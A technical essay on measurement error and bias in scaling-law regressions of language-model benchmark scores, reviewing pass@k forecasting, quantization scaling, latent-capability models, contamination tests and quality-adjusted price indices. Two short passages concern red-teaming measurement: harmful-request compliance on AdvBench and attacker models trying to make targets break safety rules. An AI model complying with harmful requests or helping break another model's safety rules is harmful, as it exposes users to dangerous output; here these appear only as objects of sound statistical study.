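A joint latent-variable model estimates each model's true capability, θ, together with the slope, β. The counts on the horizontal benchmark follow a binomial distribution with log-odds θ, and those on the vertical benchmark follow a binomial distribution with log-odds α + βθ plus scatter. The analyst assumes a distribution for θ, usually normal, and chooses the α and β that make all the counts most probable after averaging over θ. This approach needs no separate corrections for scores of zero, unequal noise or attenuation.

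Jerzak and Jessee call joint estimation the most principled approach and use it as their standard of comparison. In their simulations, the split-half correction gave very similar results. Joint estimation takes more work because the analyst has to specify how every indicator depends on the trait, and it is often impractical when the index is a principal component or comes from a machine learning method with no probability model.

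Joint estimation can still be unstable when reliability is low. Li and Ni tested a simpler joint estimator, which estimates the true variances and covariance from different measurements of the same units. With 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, its result was undefined or outside −1 to 1 in 52% of runs. Its mean squared error was 0.31, compared with 0.12 for no correction.

A joint model also cannot distinguish a shared run effect from capability using a single run. If a good prompt raises a model's scores on both benchmarks, the counts look the same as if the model were more capable. With the recipe's shared run effect and a true slope of 0, a joint model that leaves out the effect would estimate a slope of about 0.14, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.12. At a true slope of 1, it would estimate the slope correctly. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to evaluate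 the models again with different prompts, which change the run effect but not the models' capability.

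## Observed data: scores regressed on compute, model size or number of attempts

Analysts know some predictors exactly, such as the number of attempts at a problem or the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in an open model. With these predictors, any bias in the slope must come from the transformed score, the choice of data points or the shape of the fitted curve. Training compute is less certain because developers of closed models seldom publish it. In the studies below, the shape of the curve and the treatment of very low scores matter more than transform bias.

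### Success over repeated attempts

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it if it tries often enough. The measure *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a benchmark's problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The value of pass@k at large k matters for safety as well as capability, because a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will eventually reach someone if a model has millions of users. Measuring pass@k directly at large k takes thousands of attempts at every problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested ways of forecasting it from far fewer attempts.

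The most common method is a log-log regression. The model makes b attempts at each problem. For any k up to b, the share of all sets of k of these attempts that include a success is an unbiased estimate of pass@k for that problem. The analyst averages these estimates over the problems for each k from 1 to b, takes the logarithms of the averages, fits a straight line against log k and extends it to larger k. A straight line on these axes means pass@k follows a power law in k.

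All b points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a single problem, every point depends only on the number of successes, s. One lucky success therefore raises the whole curve, and the points can form a smooth line even when they are all too high. Some points are also noisier than others. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 percentage points for pass@100.

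Neither fault biases the slope by itself, but the dependence can make the usual standard error far too small.

The logarithm adds little bias either, as long as there are many successes. If a benchmark has 128 problems, all with p = 0.01, and the model makes 100 attempts at each, the transform bias is about −0.004 for pass@1 and −0.002 for pass@100. This changes the slope between them by less than 0.001. With p = 0.001 and ten attempts per problem, however, the model averages only 1.3 successes across the whole benchmark. In 28% of runs it has none, and the logarithm is infinite.

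Kazdan and colleagues list two further faults concerning the shape of the curve. Pass@k may not follow a power law at all, or may do so only at large k. In their example, the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small term that falls slowly. The large term dominates for the first few attempts and the small one later, so fitting only a short run of attempts gives the wrong exponent.

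The table shows how much forecast error the curve's shape can cause without any noise. It gives forecasts for 1,000 attempts from lines fitted to the exact values for the first ten.

| Success probabilities of the problems | True pass@1,000 | Forecast from log pass rate | Forecast from log failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 297% | 99.7% |
| All equal to 0.1% | 63% | 99% | 2.6% |

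In the first row, pass@k is k/(k + 1), which levels off towards 100% while the fitted line keeps rising and exceeds 100% after about 12 attempts. A line fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate cannot forecast more than 100%, and here it is nearly right. Its forecast is very poor in the second row, where the failure rate falls exponentially rather than as a power law. More attempts per problem would reduce noise, but these errors would disappear only if the fitted points extended much closer to the k of interest.

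The alternative that Kazdan and colleagues propose is a beta-binomial fit. In the previous section, a beta distribution described how models' accuracies vary around a line. Here it describes how one model's success probability varies from problem to problem. The analyst chooses the distribution's two parameters, a and b, to make the observed counts of successes most probable, then averages pass@k over the fitted distribution:

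pass@k = 1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

Here b is a parameter of the distribution, not the number of attempts. Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails when all earlier ones have failed. This chance rises with every failure, because repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard. With a = b = 1, the formula gives k/(k + 1), the curve in the first row of the table. The forecast always lies between 0 and 1, and a problem with no successes needs no special treatment.

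Kazdan and colleagues ran a realistic test using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three benchmarks. Code Contests contains programming problems, MATH contains competition mathematics, and AdvBench contains harmful requests, so a "success" on AdvBench means the model complied. They took the true pass@k from the full records for three to six models per benchmark. They describe fitting to between 10 and 1,000 total attempts, but their main comparison uses 10,000 total attempts, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem.

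The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and benchmarks, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The log-log forecasts were particularly poor and often predicted pass rates above 1. The researchers capped these at 1 before calculating errors, which makes the regression look more accurate than it was. A third method, by Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the problems' measured success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins. Its forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

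The test does not show how much of the regression's error came from noise and how much from the wrong curve. The table above suggests that the wrong curve alone would produce impossible forecasts, but small budgets also make the fitted slope erratic. Fitting the same regression over the same range of k, but to pass@k values from the full 10,000 attempts, could separate the two.

The comparison also changes both the estimation method and how attempts are allocated. The regression used equal numbers of attempts at every problem, whereas the proposed method gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This suits large k, where easy problems are almost certain to be solved. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the best number of attempts at a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the chance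 of solving it in one attempt. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate sampling on problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 tries.

The researchers say the benefit of this allocation is hard to isolate on their real data, so they used synthetic problems. The table shows results for forecasts at k = 1,000, based on a total of 256 attempts at 64 problems with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It gives the square root of each mean squared error.

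| Fit | Equal attempts | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Beta distribution fitted to bins | 17 points | 5 points |

Changing the fit helped more than changing the allocation. But an even spread of success rates is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial fit had the right shape by construction. Success rates on real benchmarks may not follow a beta distribution. For example, no beta distribution matches exactly if half the problems are impossible and the model solves each of the others 30% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that, even with unlimited attempts, the forecast need not converge to the true pass@k. They also suggest that power-law fits may be more workable for large laboratories, which can run many more attempts.

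### Removing the lowest scores

Dropping zeros made the slope 19% too flat in the earlier example with 30 questions, and analysts of real models often discard low scores too. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work out which way its filter moves the slopes. *Quantization* saves memory by storing a trained model's weights with fewer bits. The researchers quantized five Qwen3 models, with nominal sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in many ways and tested them on 14 benchmarks, which they sorted into memorization, application and reasoning.

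Zhou and colleagues first corrected accuracy for guesses to get q, then regressed ln(−ln q) on the logarithms of model size and *group size*, the number of weights that share one scaling factor. They also included transformed values of the number of bits and the amount of sample text used to tune the quantization. Krajewski and colleagues used the same ln(−ln q) transform, which falls as accuracy rises. It is undefined when q is zero or negative, and Zhou and colleagues removed every configuration with q at or below 0.01.

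This kind of filter usually flattens the slope, because the lowest scores tend to come from the weakest models, at one end of the plot, and removing them brings the average at that end closer to the average at the other. The slope flattens exactly when the removed points lie on the worse side of the line fitted to the remaining ones, and it steepens when they lie on the better side.

Zhou and colleagues report that the filter removed exactly six configurations, all with the smallest model, three bits per weight and the largest group size, 1,024. Their list of experiments contains only four configurations with these settings, so the six probably add up removals from several regressions. Two further clues suggest which ones:

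- The regression on all 14 benchmarks used 165 configurations. That is the number expected if none are missing, since each of the five models has 16 three-bit configurations, 16 four-bit ones and a single eight-bit one.
- In a complete grid, adding group size to the regression cannot change the exponent for model size. In the overall and application regressions, that exponent is the same to three decimals with and without group size. It changes from −0.313 to −0.315 for memorization and from −0.398 to −0.405 for reasoning.

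The removed points therefore probably belong to the memorization and reasoning regressions. The published formulas for these two tasks predict a q between 2% and 3% at the removed settings, but the measured values were 1% or less, which puts the points on the worse side of the fitted surface. The points also lie at the extremes of model size and group size and at the lowest number of bits in the regression, so removing them flattened all three slopes.

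The size of the effect is unknown because the published results omit the removed scores. If all four configurations were missing from the reasoning regression, restoring them with a q of exactly 1% would raise the exponent for group size from 0.087 to 0.094, and restoring them with a q of 0.1% would raise it to about 0.106. The published standard error is 0.010. The exponent is 0.064 for memorization and 0.069 for application, so a filter that affects only some of the regressions can change the comparison between kinds of task, which is the paper's main subject.

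Chance also affects which configurations pass the filter. If the reasoning score is a plain average of the five benchmarks' corrected accuracies, its standard deviation for a model close to guessing is about 0.8 percentage points by the binomial formula, partly because one benchmark has only 500 questions and another offers only two possible answers. A configuration with a true q of 1% would then pass the filter about half the time. A configuration that truly does no better than guessing has an infinite transformed score, so no straight line can include it, and the fitted slopes describe only configurations that still do better than guessing.

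Zhou and colleagues also left all 80 two-bit configurations out of the overall regression, because small models scored no better than guessing at that precision. Selecting data by a predictor, such as the number of bits, is harmless only if the same linear relationship holds at every precision, and here it does not. For memorization with the larger models, the exponent for group size was about 0.60 at two bits, roughly ten times its value in the main fit, so the published slopes should not be extended to two bits.

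### Averaging over checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks and, in part of their study, tested whether less noise leads to better forecasts. They used models of 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the performance of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion. They first fitted a formula that predicts the loss on correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens, then an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. Because they fitted the S-shaped curve directly to the scores, without taking log-odds, their forecasts have no transform bias.

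The noise measure was the standard deviation of the 13B model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints, divided by their mean. Across the 30 benchmarks, its correlation with the size of the forecast error was 0.65. Some correlation would arise even with a perfect curve, because noise in the target score adds to the forecast error. Heineman and colleagues conclude that an error smaller than the target's noise is due to luck.

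They then averaged the small models' scores over several final checkpoints before fitting, and compared the forecasts with those from the last checkpoint alone. They averaged the large model's scores in both cases. Averaging the small models' scores reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The table gives some of the relative errors.

| Forecast quantity | Last checkpoint only | Averaged checkpoints |
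|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.46% | 3.85% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4.13% | 2.48% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 8.44% | 8.43% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.71% | 8.85% |
| Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | 11.33% | 2.30% |
| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 1.03% | 0.86% |

These figures are for *bits per byte*, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length, so they do not show how much averaging helps forecasts of accuracy.

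The evidence for averaging is modest. If averaging had no effect, at least 20 of the 30 benchmarks would still improve by chance about 5% of the time, and each error in the table comes from a single forecast. Averaging reduces only the scatter between checkpoints and cannot correct a curve of the wrong shape, which may be why the error on ARC Challenge hardly changed. The choice of measure made a bigger difference. Heineman and colleagues found, in a separate comparison using models of up to one billion parameters, that bits per byte gave a smaller relative error than the usual measure on 73% of benchmarks. For the 30-benchmark average, the error fell from 2.3% to 0.4%.

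### Model size and latent capability

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares trends in raw scores with trends in *latent* scores, which a statistical model infers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The data come from more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The statistical model gives each submission one general ability and a separate specific ability for each benchmark. General ability rises by 1.05 for every tenfold increase in the submitted model's number of parameters.

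Most of the specific abilities barely change with model size. The slope is 0.52 for MMLU-Pro, 0.13 for the mathematics benchmark and between −0.08 and 0.07 for the other four. A raw score on one of those four can still rise steeply with size, because every benchmark also depends on general ability. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a rising raw reasoning score whether larger models have gained anything specific to reasoning.

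Hardy and colleagues measure how stable a slope is by dividing its square by the sum of that square and the slope's variance between settings. They call this ratio the slope's reliability, which is a different quantity from λ. For raw scores it is 0.53, so the slope's standard deviation across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of post-training is nearly as large as the slope itself. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of this variation and differences between contributors for 17%.

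The reliability for general ability is 0.97, but the increase from 0.53 does not measure how much noise was removed. The researchers estimated the second figure by refitting the model to different samples of questions, so it describes how much the slope depends on the questions. They caution that the two figures are not directly interchangeable.

Without controls, the latent scores rose less with model size than the raw leaderboard average did. When the researchers also modelled the effects of contributor and post-training, the latent trend became about as strong as the raw one. They conclude that uncontrolled noise had attenuated the effect of size.

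Attenuation in its usual sense cannot explain this, because model size is on the horizontal axis and is measured almost exactly. The paper also proves that if a raw score equals a constant times latent ability, plus noise unrelated to size, then the raw slope equals that constant times the latent slope, so the noise has no effect on it. The constant only converts units of ability into benchmark points, though it makes raw slopes on different benchmarks hard to compare.

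A more plausible explanation is shrinkage, since the latent scores are averages over each model's plausible abilities. Shrinkage on the vertical axis multiplies the slope by λ, unlike shrinkage on the horizontal axis. The version with controls also includes model size, so it pulls each score toward the value expected for a model of that size, which preserves the slope. The controls may also explain some of the difference if contributors who make larger models train them differently. To draw the trends, the researchers converted the latent scores to a scale from 1 to 100 and then took logarithms, which makes the steepness harder to judge.

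The 4,000 submissions also contain less information than 4,000 independent models would. Many are modified or merged copies of a few base models, and copies of the same model share its strengths and weaknesses. A regression that treats the submissions as independent gives too narrow a confidence interval for the slope, and the most frequently copied families influence the slope most. Hardy and colleagues included contributor effects partly to deal with this.

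### Estimated training compute

The size of the error in outside estimates of closed models' training compute is uncertain, but one can ask how large it would need to be to change a conclusion. Mertens and colleagues' slope for major developers fell from 1.10 in the half of models with less compute to 0.47 in the half with more. Diminishing returns could explain the drop, but attenuation would also lower the slope if the upper half contains more closed models with uncertain compute.

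Suppose the true slope is 1.10 in both halves, the compute figures are exact in the lower half, and errors do not change which half a model belongs to. Errors in compute would then explain the whole drop only if the reliability of compute in the upper half were 0.47/1.10, or 0.43. If true compute in that half has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the errors would need a standard deviation of 0.58 orders of magnitude, which is almost a factor of four. Typical errors of a factor of two would reduce the slope only to 0.81. Errors in compute could therefore explain a good part of the drop, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

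This calculation assumes classical errors, and the slope would flatten less if some of the error were Berkson error. Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using an assumed slope, creates a different problem. A lucky score then also raises the compute estimate, and γ, the slope among the errors, equals the assumed slope. If the same scores were regressed on these estimates, the fitted slope would partly reflect the assumed one.

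## Observed data: scores regressed on a capability measure built from other scores

Analysts who distrust compute figures can plot one test's scores against a capability measure built from other tests, but that measure contains benchmark noise. If the scores and the measure come from separate questions and runs, the formulas predict a slope equal to the true slope multiplied by λ, the measure's reliability. If they share errors, the slope moves toward γ, the slope from regressing the errors in the scores on the errors in the measure.

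### Principal components

The method comes from Ruan and colleagues, who collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. They reduced these scores to three principal components, which explain about 97% of the variation, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy on another task from a weighted sum of the components. The fit minimises squared errors in accuracy, and the components are sums of untransformed accuracies, so neither axis has transform bias.

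They also kept the outcome out of the axis. Most of their outcomes were separate tests, such as unscrambling words or multi-step agent tasks. When the outcome was the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, or simple arithmetic that GSM8K may already cover, they removed GSM8K from the components. They kept the outcome out so that the prediction wouldn't be trivial, but doing so also makes γ zero for noise from question choice and answer sampling.

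Attenuation remains, and it affects the components unequally. Every component's weight vector has the same length, so if all benchmarks are equally noisy, all components contain the same amount of noise, but they differ greatly in how much real variation they contain. Suppose the first component explains 80% of the total variance and noise makes up 1% of that component's variance. A third component that explains 5% of the total has a sixteenth of the first one's variance, so noise makes up 16% of it and its λ is 0.84.

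In Ruan and colleagues' data, the third component mainly reflects programming, which they measured with the 164 problems of HumanEval. A single HumanEval score of 30% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so this component could be even less reliable. If so, attenuation would shrink the estimated importance of programming more than that of general ability. The researchers found that programming matters a great deal for how well a model performs as an agent, and noise in the component would have hidden part of that relationship rather than created it. However, the estimate rests on fewer than 30 models.

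Ruan and colleagues did not correct for noise. They treated the components as directly observable, which they considered an advantage over estimating hidden abilities. A flattened slope does no harm when an analyst predicts the results of new models from the same population, but Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models and forecast strong ones. If the strong models' true average is higher than the weak models' by Δ, the forecast rises by only λβΔ and falls short by (1 − λ)βΔ.

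For the agent benchmarks, they also chose the test set by the outcome, holding out the models with the top 10% of scores. This removes the capable models that did well as agents from the fit but keeps those that did badly, which lowers the upper end of the curve even if the axis is exact. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, one of the two agent benchmarks, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which either effect could explain.

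Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them about four months later on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model they had used to fit the curves. The forecasts were accurate for four tasks that earlier research had called "emergent" because models seemed to master them suddenly at some scale. On GSM8K, the forecasts were reasonable when models reasoned step by step and "a bit off" when models answered directly, but still better than forecasts from training compute. They also reported reasonable forecasts on three harder benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because they chose those benchmarks and fitted new curves for them after the preregistration.

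These results are better evidence that the method forecasts well than that its fitted slopes are correct. If a strong model's true log-odds are 4, a slope that is 20% too flat could give a forecast of 3.2. The corresponding accuracies are 98% and 96%, so the forecast would look successful despite the error in the slope.

The unit of the capability axis is also uncertain. Ruan and colleagues express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, and they derive the conversion from the three Llama 2 models. An error in the conversion would not change the forecasts, but it would stretch or compress the whole axis and so change the slope per tenfold increase in compute.

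They acknowledge that they do not account for *contamination*, in which benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. Contamination can raise scores on both axes at once even if they share no questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on competition mathematics. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. In log-odds, the model's lead is 2.2 on BBH and 2.4 in mathematics.

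Zhang and colleagues did not try to establish the cause. If the excess is an error rather than real capability, the ratio of the two errors gives a γ of about 1.1 for this model, and adding questions to either test would not reduce it.

### A model with an error term

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) objects that scaling-law methods such as Ruan and colleagues' ignore measurement error. A *latent factor model*, the usual tool in psychology, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. Principal components have no error term, so quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an unusual answer format, become part of the estimated capability. Kearns argues that the components therefore fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and generalise poorly to others.

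How much this matters depends on how many tests contribute to a component. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BBH subtasks, most with 250 questions. Suppose the models' general ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds and accuracies are near 50%. An average of all 19 subtasks would have a λ of 0.997 if the only noise came from the sampling of questions. Models also have strengths and weaknesses on particular subtasks, and if these have a standard deviation of 0.5 too, λ falls to 0.95. For a component that depends on only three subtasks, λ would be 0.74. The objection is therefore weak for a broad first component and much stronger for the narrower ones.

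Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, keeps the error terms and lets the number of parameters influence the hidden abilities. It also transforms each subtask score before estimating them:

ln[(p − c) / (1 − p)]

where c is the guessing rate. This equals the log-odds of accuracy corrected for guessing, so the transform has the problems derived earlier for weak models. Eight of the 19 subtasks offer only two answers. On 250 such questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% has a corrected accuracy of 10%. Guessing multiplies the variance of its log-odds by 11, raising their standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.70. The model also scores 50% or lower in about 6% of evaluations, and the transformed score is then undefined. An error term can absorb extra variance, but it cannot supply a value for those scores.

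Kearns tested the two approaches by estimating capabilities from some subtasks and predicting scores on a held-out one, so the predicted scores were not used to build the capability measure. The structured model predicted held-out scores more accurately than the principal-component method. The two differ in several ways, including their use of model size and their transforms, so the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from the error terms. More accurate predictions also do not guarantee a more accurate slope.

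Errors that affect all subtasks are a problem for both methods. If the leaderboard's prompt wording suits a model badly, the model scores lower on every subtask. A separate error term for each subtask cannot capture this, so the lower scores look like low general ability. The score on the held-out subtask is also lower, which makes the prediction look better.

Kearns's other complaint is that the dominant ability in earlier models is largely a stand-in for model size. The studies Kearns reviews give this mixed support. Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and found that one of three abilities had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, so size accounted for about half its variance. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found that size explained only 25% of the variance in their general ability. Zhang and colleagues found that only the first of their three principal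 components rose steadily with training compute. The first component is clearly related to scale, but models of the same size still differ a lot.

### AIME against MATH-500

Zhang and colleagues also used a single benchmark as the capability axis, to look for contamination. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2025 has 30 questions, and models released before it took place could not have trained on them. If later models had seen the questions, they should do better on AIME than their results on other mathematics tests suggest. The researchers fitted

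log-odds of AIME accuracy = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 accuracy + δ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

where MATH-500 is a set of 500 older competition problems. A straight line is reasonable here because, if accuracy on each test is a logistic function of compute, the two sets of true log-odds are linearly related. The regression included 90 models. The estimate of δ was positive, with a p-value of 0.15.

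The two tests share no questions, so the main predicted effect is ordinary attenuation from noise in the control variable. This produces a false δ of (1 − λ)βΔ, where Δ is the later models' true average on MATH-500 minus the earlier models'. The bias is upward if later models are stronger.

Suppose β and Δ are both 1 and true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. At an accuracy of 95%, sampling 500 questions gives a noise variance of 0.042 and a λ of 0.96. The false δ is then 0.04, or one percentage point on AIME for a model near 50%. If differences in prompts and settings add run effects with a standard deviation of 0.3, λ falls to 0.88 and the false δ rises to 0.12, or about three points. Noise could therefore explain a small shift, but is very unlikely to explain a large one.

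Zhang and colleagues kept only models within the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups cover, but this does not remove the bias. The best estimate of a model's true ability lies between its measured score and its group's average. Among models with the same measured score, the later ones are therefore likely to be more capable, by (1 − λ)Δ on average. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, this difference is the same at every score, so δ has the same bias with or without the restriction.

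The restriction can also remove scores close to 100%, where log-odds are noisiest (the noise variance at 99% is almost five times that at 95%). It also prevents models outside the shared range from distorting the comparison. If MATH-500 stopped distinguishing between the strongest models while AIME still did, the relationship would bend upward at the top, where only later models score. In a regression on all the models, this bend could look like a shift after AIME.

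Some errors would push δ down instead:

- Contamination of MATH-500 may have grown over time. All the models postdate this benchmark, but if later ones had seen more of it, their MATH-500 scores would be too high and their AIME results would look disappointing by comparison.
- A model released soon after the examination may have finished collecting training data before it. Such models cannot have seen the questions, so they dilute any effect in the later group.
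- A model with a true AIME accuracy of 95% gets all 30 questions right in 21% of single runs, and its log-odds are then infinite. If an analyst drops such scores, most of the losses will come from the strong, later group.

The statistical uncertainty is also large. With 90 models, a two-sided p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimated shift, so the data are consistent with no shift and with one more than twice the estimate. As a rough illustration of the test's power, suppose each group had 45 models and their results scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 0.47 in log-odds, or 11 percentage points near 50%.

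A clear positive shift would not prove contamination either, because developers may have found training methods that help more with hard competition problems than with MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found that the best mathematics scores at a given level of compute rose over time on a different benchmark, while results on most other subjects were fairly stable. They reasonably conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores but that modest contamination remains possible.

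### Gaps between two models

The outcome of some tests depends on two models, such as an attacker that tries to make a target break its safety rules. An analyst could regress the log-odds of the attacker's success on the *capability gap*, which is the attacker's benchmark log-odds minus the target's.

The gap contains the noise of both scores. If the analyst pairs attackers and targets at random from equally varied groups, the true variance and the noise variance both double, so λ is the same as for one score. Pairing models of similar strength shrinks the true gaps but not the noise, so λ falls. With 100 questions, accuracies near 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5 in true log-odds, λ is 0.86 under random pairing and 0.56 if the paired models' abilities correlate at 0.8.

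Fitting a separate line for each target avoids the attenuation caused by noise in the target's score. An error in that score shifts all the target's points sideways by the same amount, which changes the line's intercept but not its slope. Noise in the attackers' scores still attenuates the slope.

Treating pairs as independent exaggerates the precision of the result. Twenty attackers and 20 targets make 400 pairs but have only 40 capability scores between them, so an error in one score affects 20 pairs. Resampling whole models instead of pairs gives a wider, more realistic confidence interval, but it doesn't correct the attenuation.

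### Prices at constant capability

Capability can also be a control variable in a study of something else. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates how fast the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026 when capability is held constant. The regression is

log price = α + β × capability + an effect for each month

and the fall in the month effects gives the fall in price. Zhu fits it repeatedly in overlapping 13-month windows, so that β, the price gradient, can change over time.

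The capability scale is estimated from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The log-odds of each score are fitted as a linear function of the model's capability, with a separate line for each benchmark. The residual standard deviation is 0.449. Sampling questions would cause that much noise on a 20-question benchmark at 50% accuracy, so on larger benchmarks most of the residual must have other causes. Zhu moved scores of exactly 0% and 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points. Halving this adjustment barely changed the estimated annual fall in log price, from 0.50 to 0.49.

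Prices and benchmark scores come from separate sources, so γ should be about zero and attenuation is the main concern. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, while their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months. The whole quality-adjusted price decline therefore comes from multiplying the gain in capability by the gradient. Attenuation flattens the gradient, which makes the estimated decline too slow. This is again the bias in a group coefficient, with months as the groups.

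Zhu compared three ways of handling the noise in capability, each with and without six suspect benchmarks.

| Treatment of capability | Median gradient, all benchmarks | Annual fall in log price, all benchmarks | Median gradient, without the six | Annual fall in log price, without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Shrinkage toward the cohort average | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
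| Uncorrected estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

An annual fall of 0.51 in logs is about 40%, and one of 0.89 is about 59%. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.73, but its prices for the last month came from a different source, and that change caused the month's drop.

*Plausible values* are random draws from the range of capabilities that fit a model's scores. Zhu chose this method in advance, drew 20 values for each model and combined the regressions. The draws use benchmark scores but not prices, which flattens the gradient. Suppose two models have identical scores, but one costs ten times as much. If price rises with capability, the more expensive model is probably more capable, yet both models' values are drawn from the same range. The method of composition, which Jerzak and Jessee criticise for flattening slopes, has the same problem. In Zhu's data, the gradient from plausible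 values was typically 0.61 times the gradient from uncorrected estimates.

Typical measurement errors are too small to explain such a large reduction. The median standard error of capability is 0.135, and the variance of true capability among models released in the same month is 0.275, which gives a λ of 0.94. But attenuation depends on the average squared error, and some standard errors are as high as 3.3, so a minority of poorly measured models probably causes most of the attenuation. These are mostly weaker models, because laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks.

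Including prices in the model that generates the draws would remove this source of attenuation if that model were correct. Zhu instead tried *regression calibration*, which shrinks each estimate toward the average for its cohort (the models first priced in the same month) and shrinks the least precise estimates most. The gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.82, even though the method should undo attenuation when errors are classical, and shrinking every estimate toward one common average by the same factor can only steepen a gradient.

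A likely reason is that calibration shrinks differences within cohorts but preserves differences between them. Zhu's estimates imply that the variance of true capability between cohorts is 0.55, twice the variance within them. New models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so price probably rises more steeply with capability within a cohort than between cohorts. Calibration then gives more weight to the flatter relationship between cohorts. In an extreme case, where price depends only on a model's capability relative to its cohort and λ within cohorts is 0.5, calibration would lower the gradient by 20%. The least precise estimates, which calibration moves the most, may also have made the uncorrected gradient steeper.

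Shrinking toward one average for all models also changes the estimate, giving an annual fall of 0.63 instead of 0.75, possibly because it pulls poorly measured new models down toward older ones and understates the gain in capability. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right. Plausible values drawn without prices are known to bias the estimate toward a slower decline, so 0.51 is probably too low for the full set of benchmarks. The calibrated figure depends on assumptions about cohorts, and its confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.07 does not include uncertainty in capability.

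Removing the six suspect benchmarks changed the results more than any treatment of noise did. These six belong to a set of ten that link older models to newer ones, and they behaved differently for models released in different years, which could be a sign of contamination. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but halved the uncorrected gradient. Extra noise from using fewer benchmarks is an unlikely cause, because it should have widened the gap between plausible values and uncorrected estimates. Instead, the gap narrowed, and the ratio of the two median gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.88. The removal mainly changed the distances between models on the capability scale, and a correction for noise cannot determine which distances are right.

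## Observed data: capability trends over release dates

Release dates are known exactly, so a regression of capability on release date has no attenuation bias from errors in the dates. The slope is still biased if the average error in the capability scores rises or falls over time, which can happen because of how analysts construct the scores or choose models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can separate models only within a limited range of ability, so no single test covers many years of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

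score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic curve, a *sigmoid* or S-shaped function. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The researchers estimated all of these together by least squares from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to fix the scale. Dates and compute play no part in the fit.

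If a model has only one score and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α are known, fitting the sigmoid and taking log-odds give the same capability estimate, C = D + (log-odds)/α. The two methods differ once a model has several scores. Suppose ten benchmarks have 100 questions each and the same difficulty and slope. Averaging the ten log-odds leaves the transform bias of a 100-question test. The sigmoid fit matches the average of the ten scores, so it has the bias of a 1,000-question test, a tenth as large.

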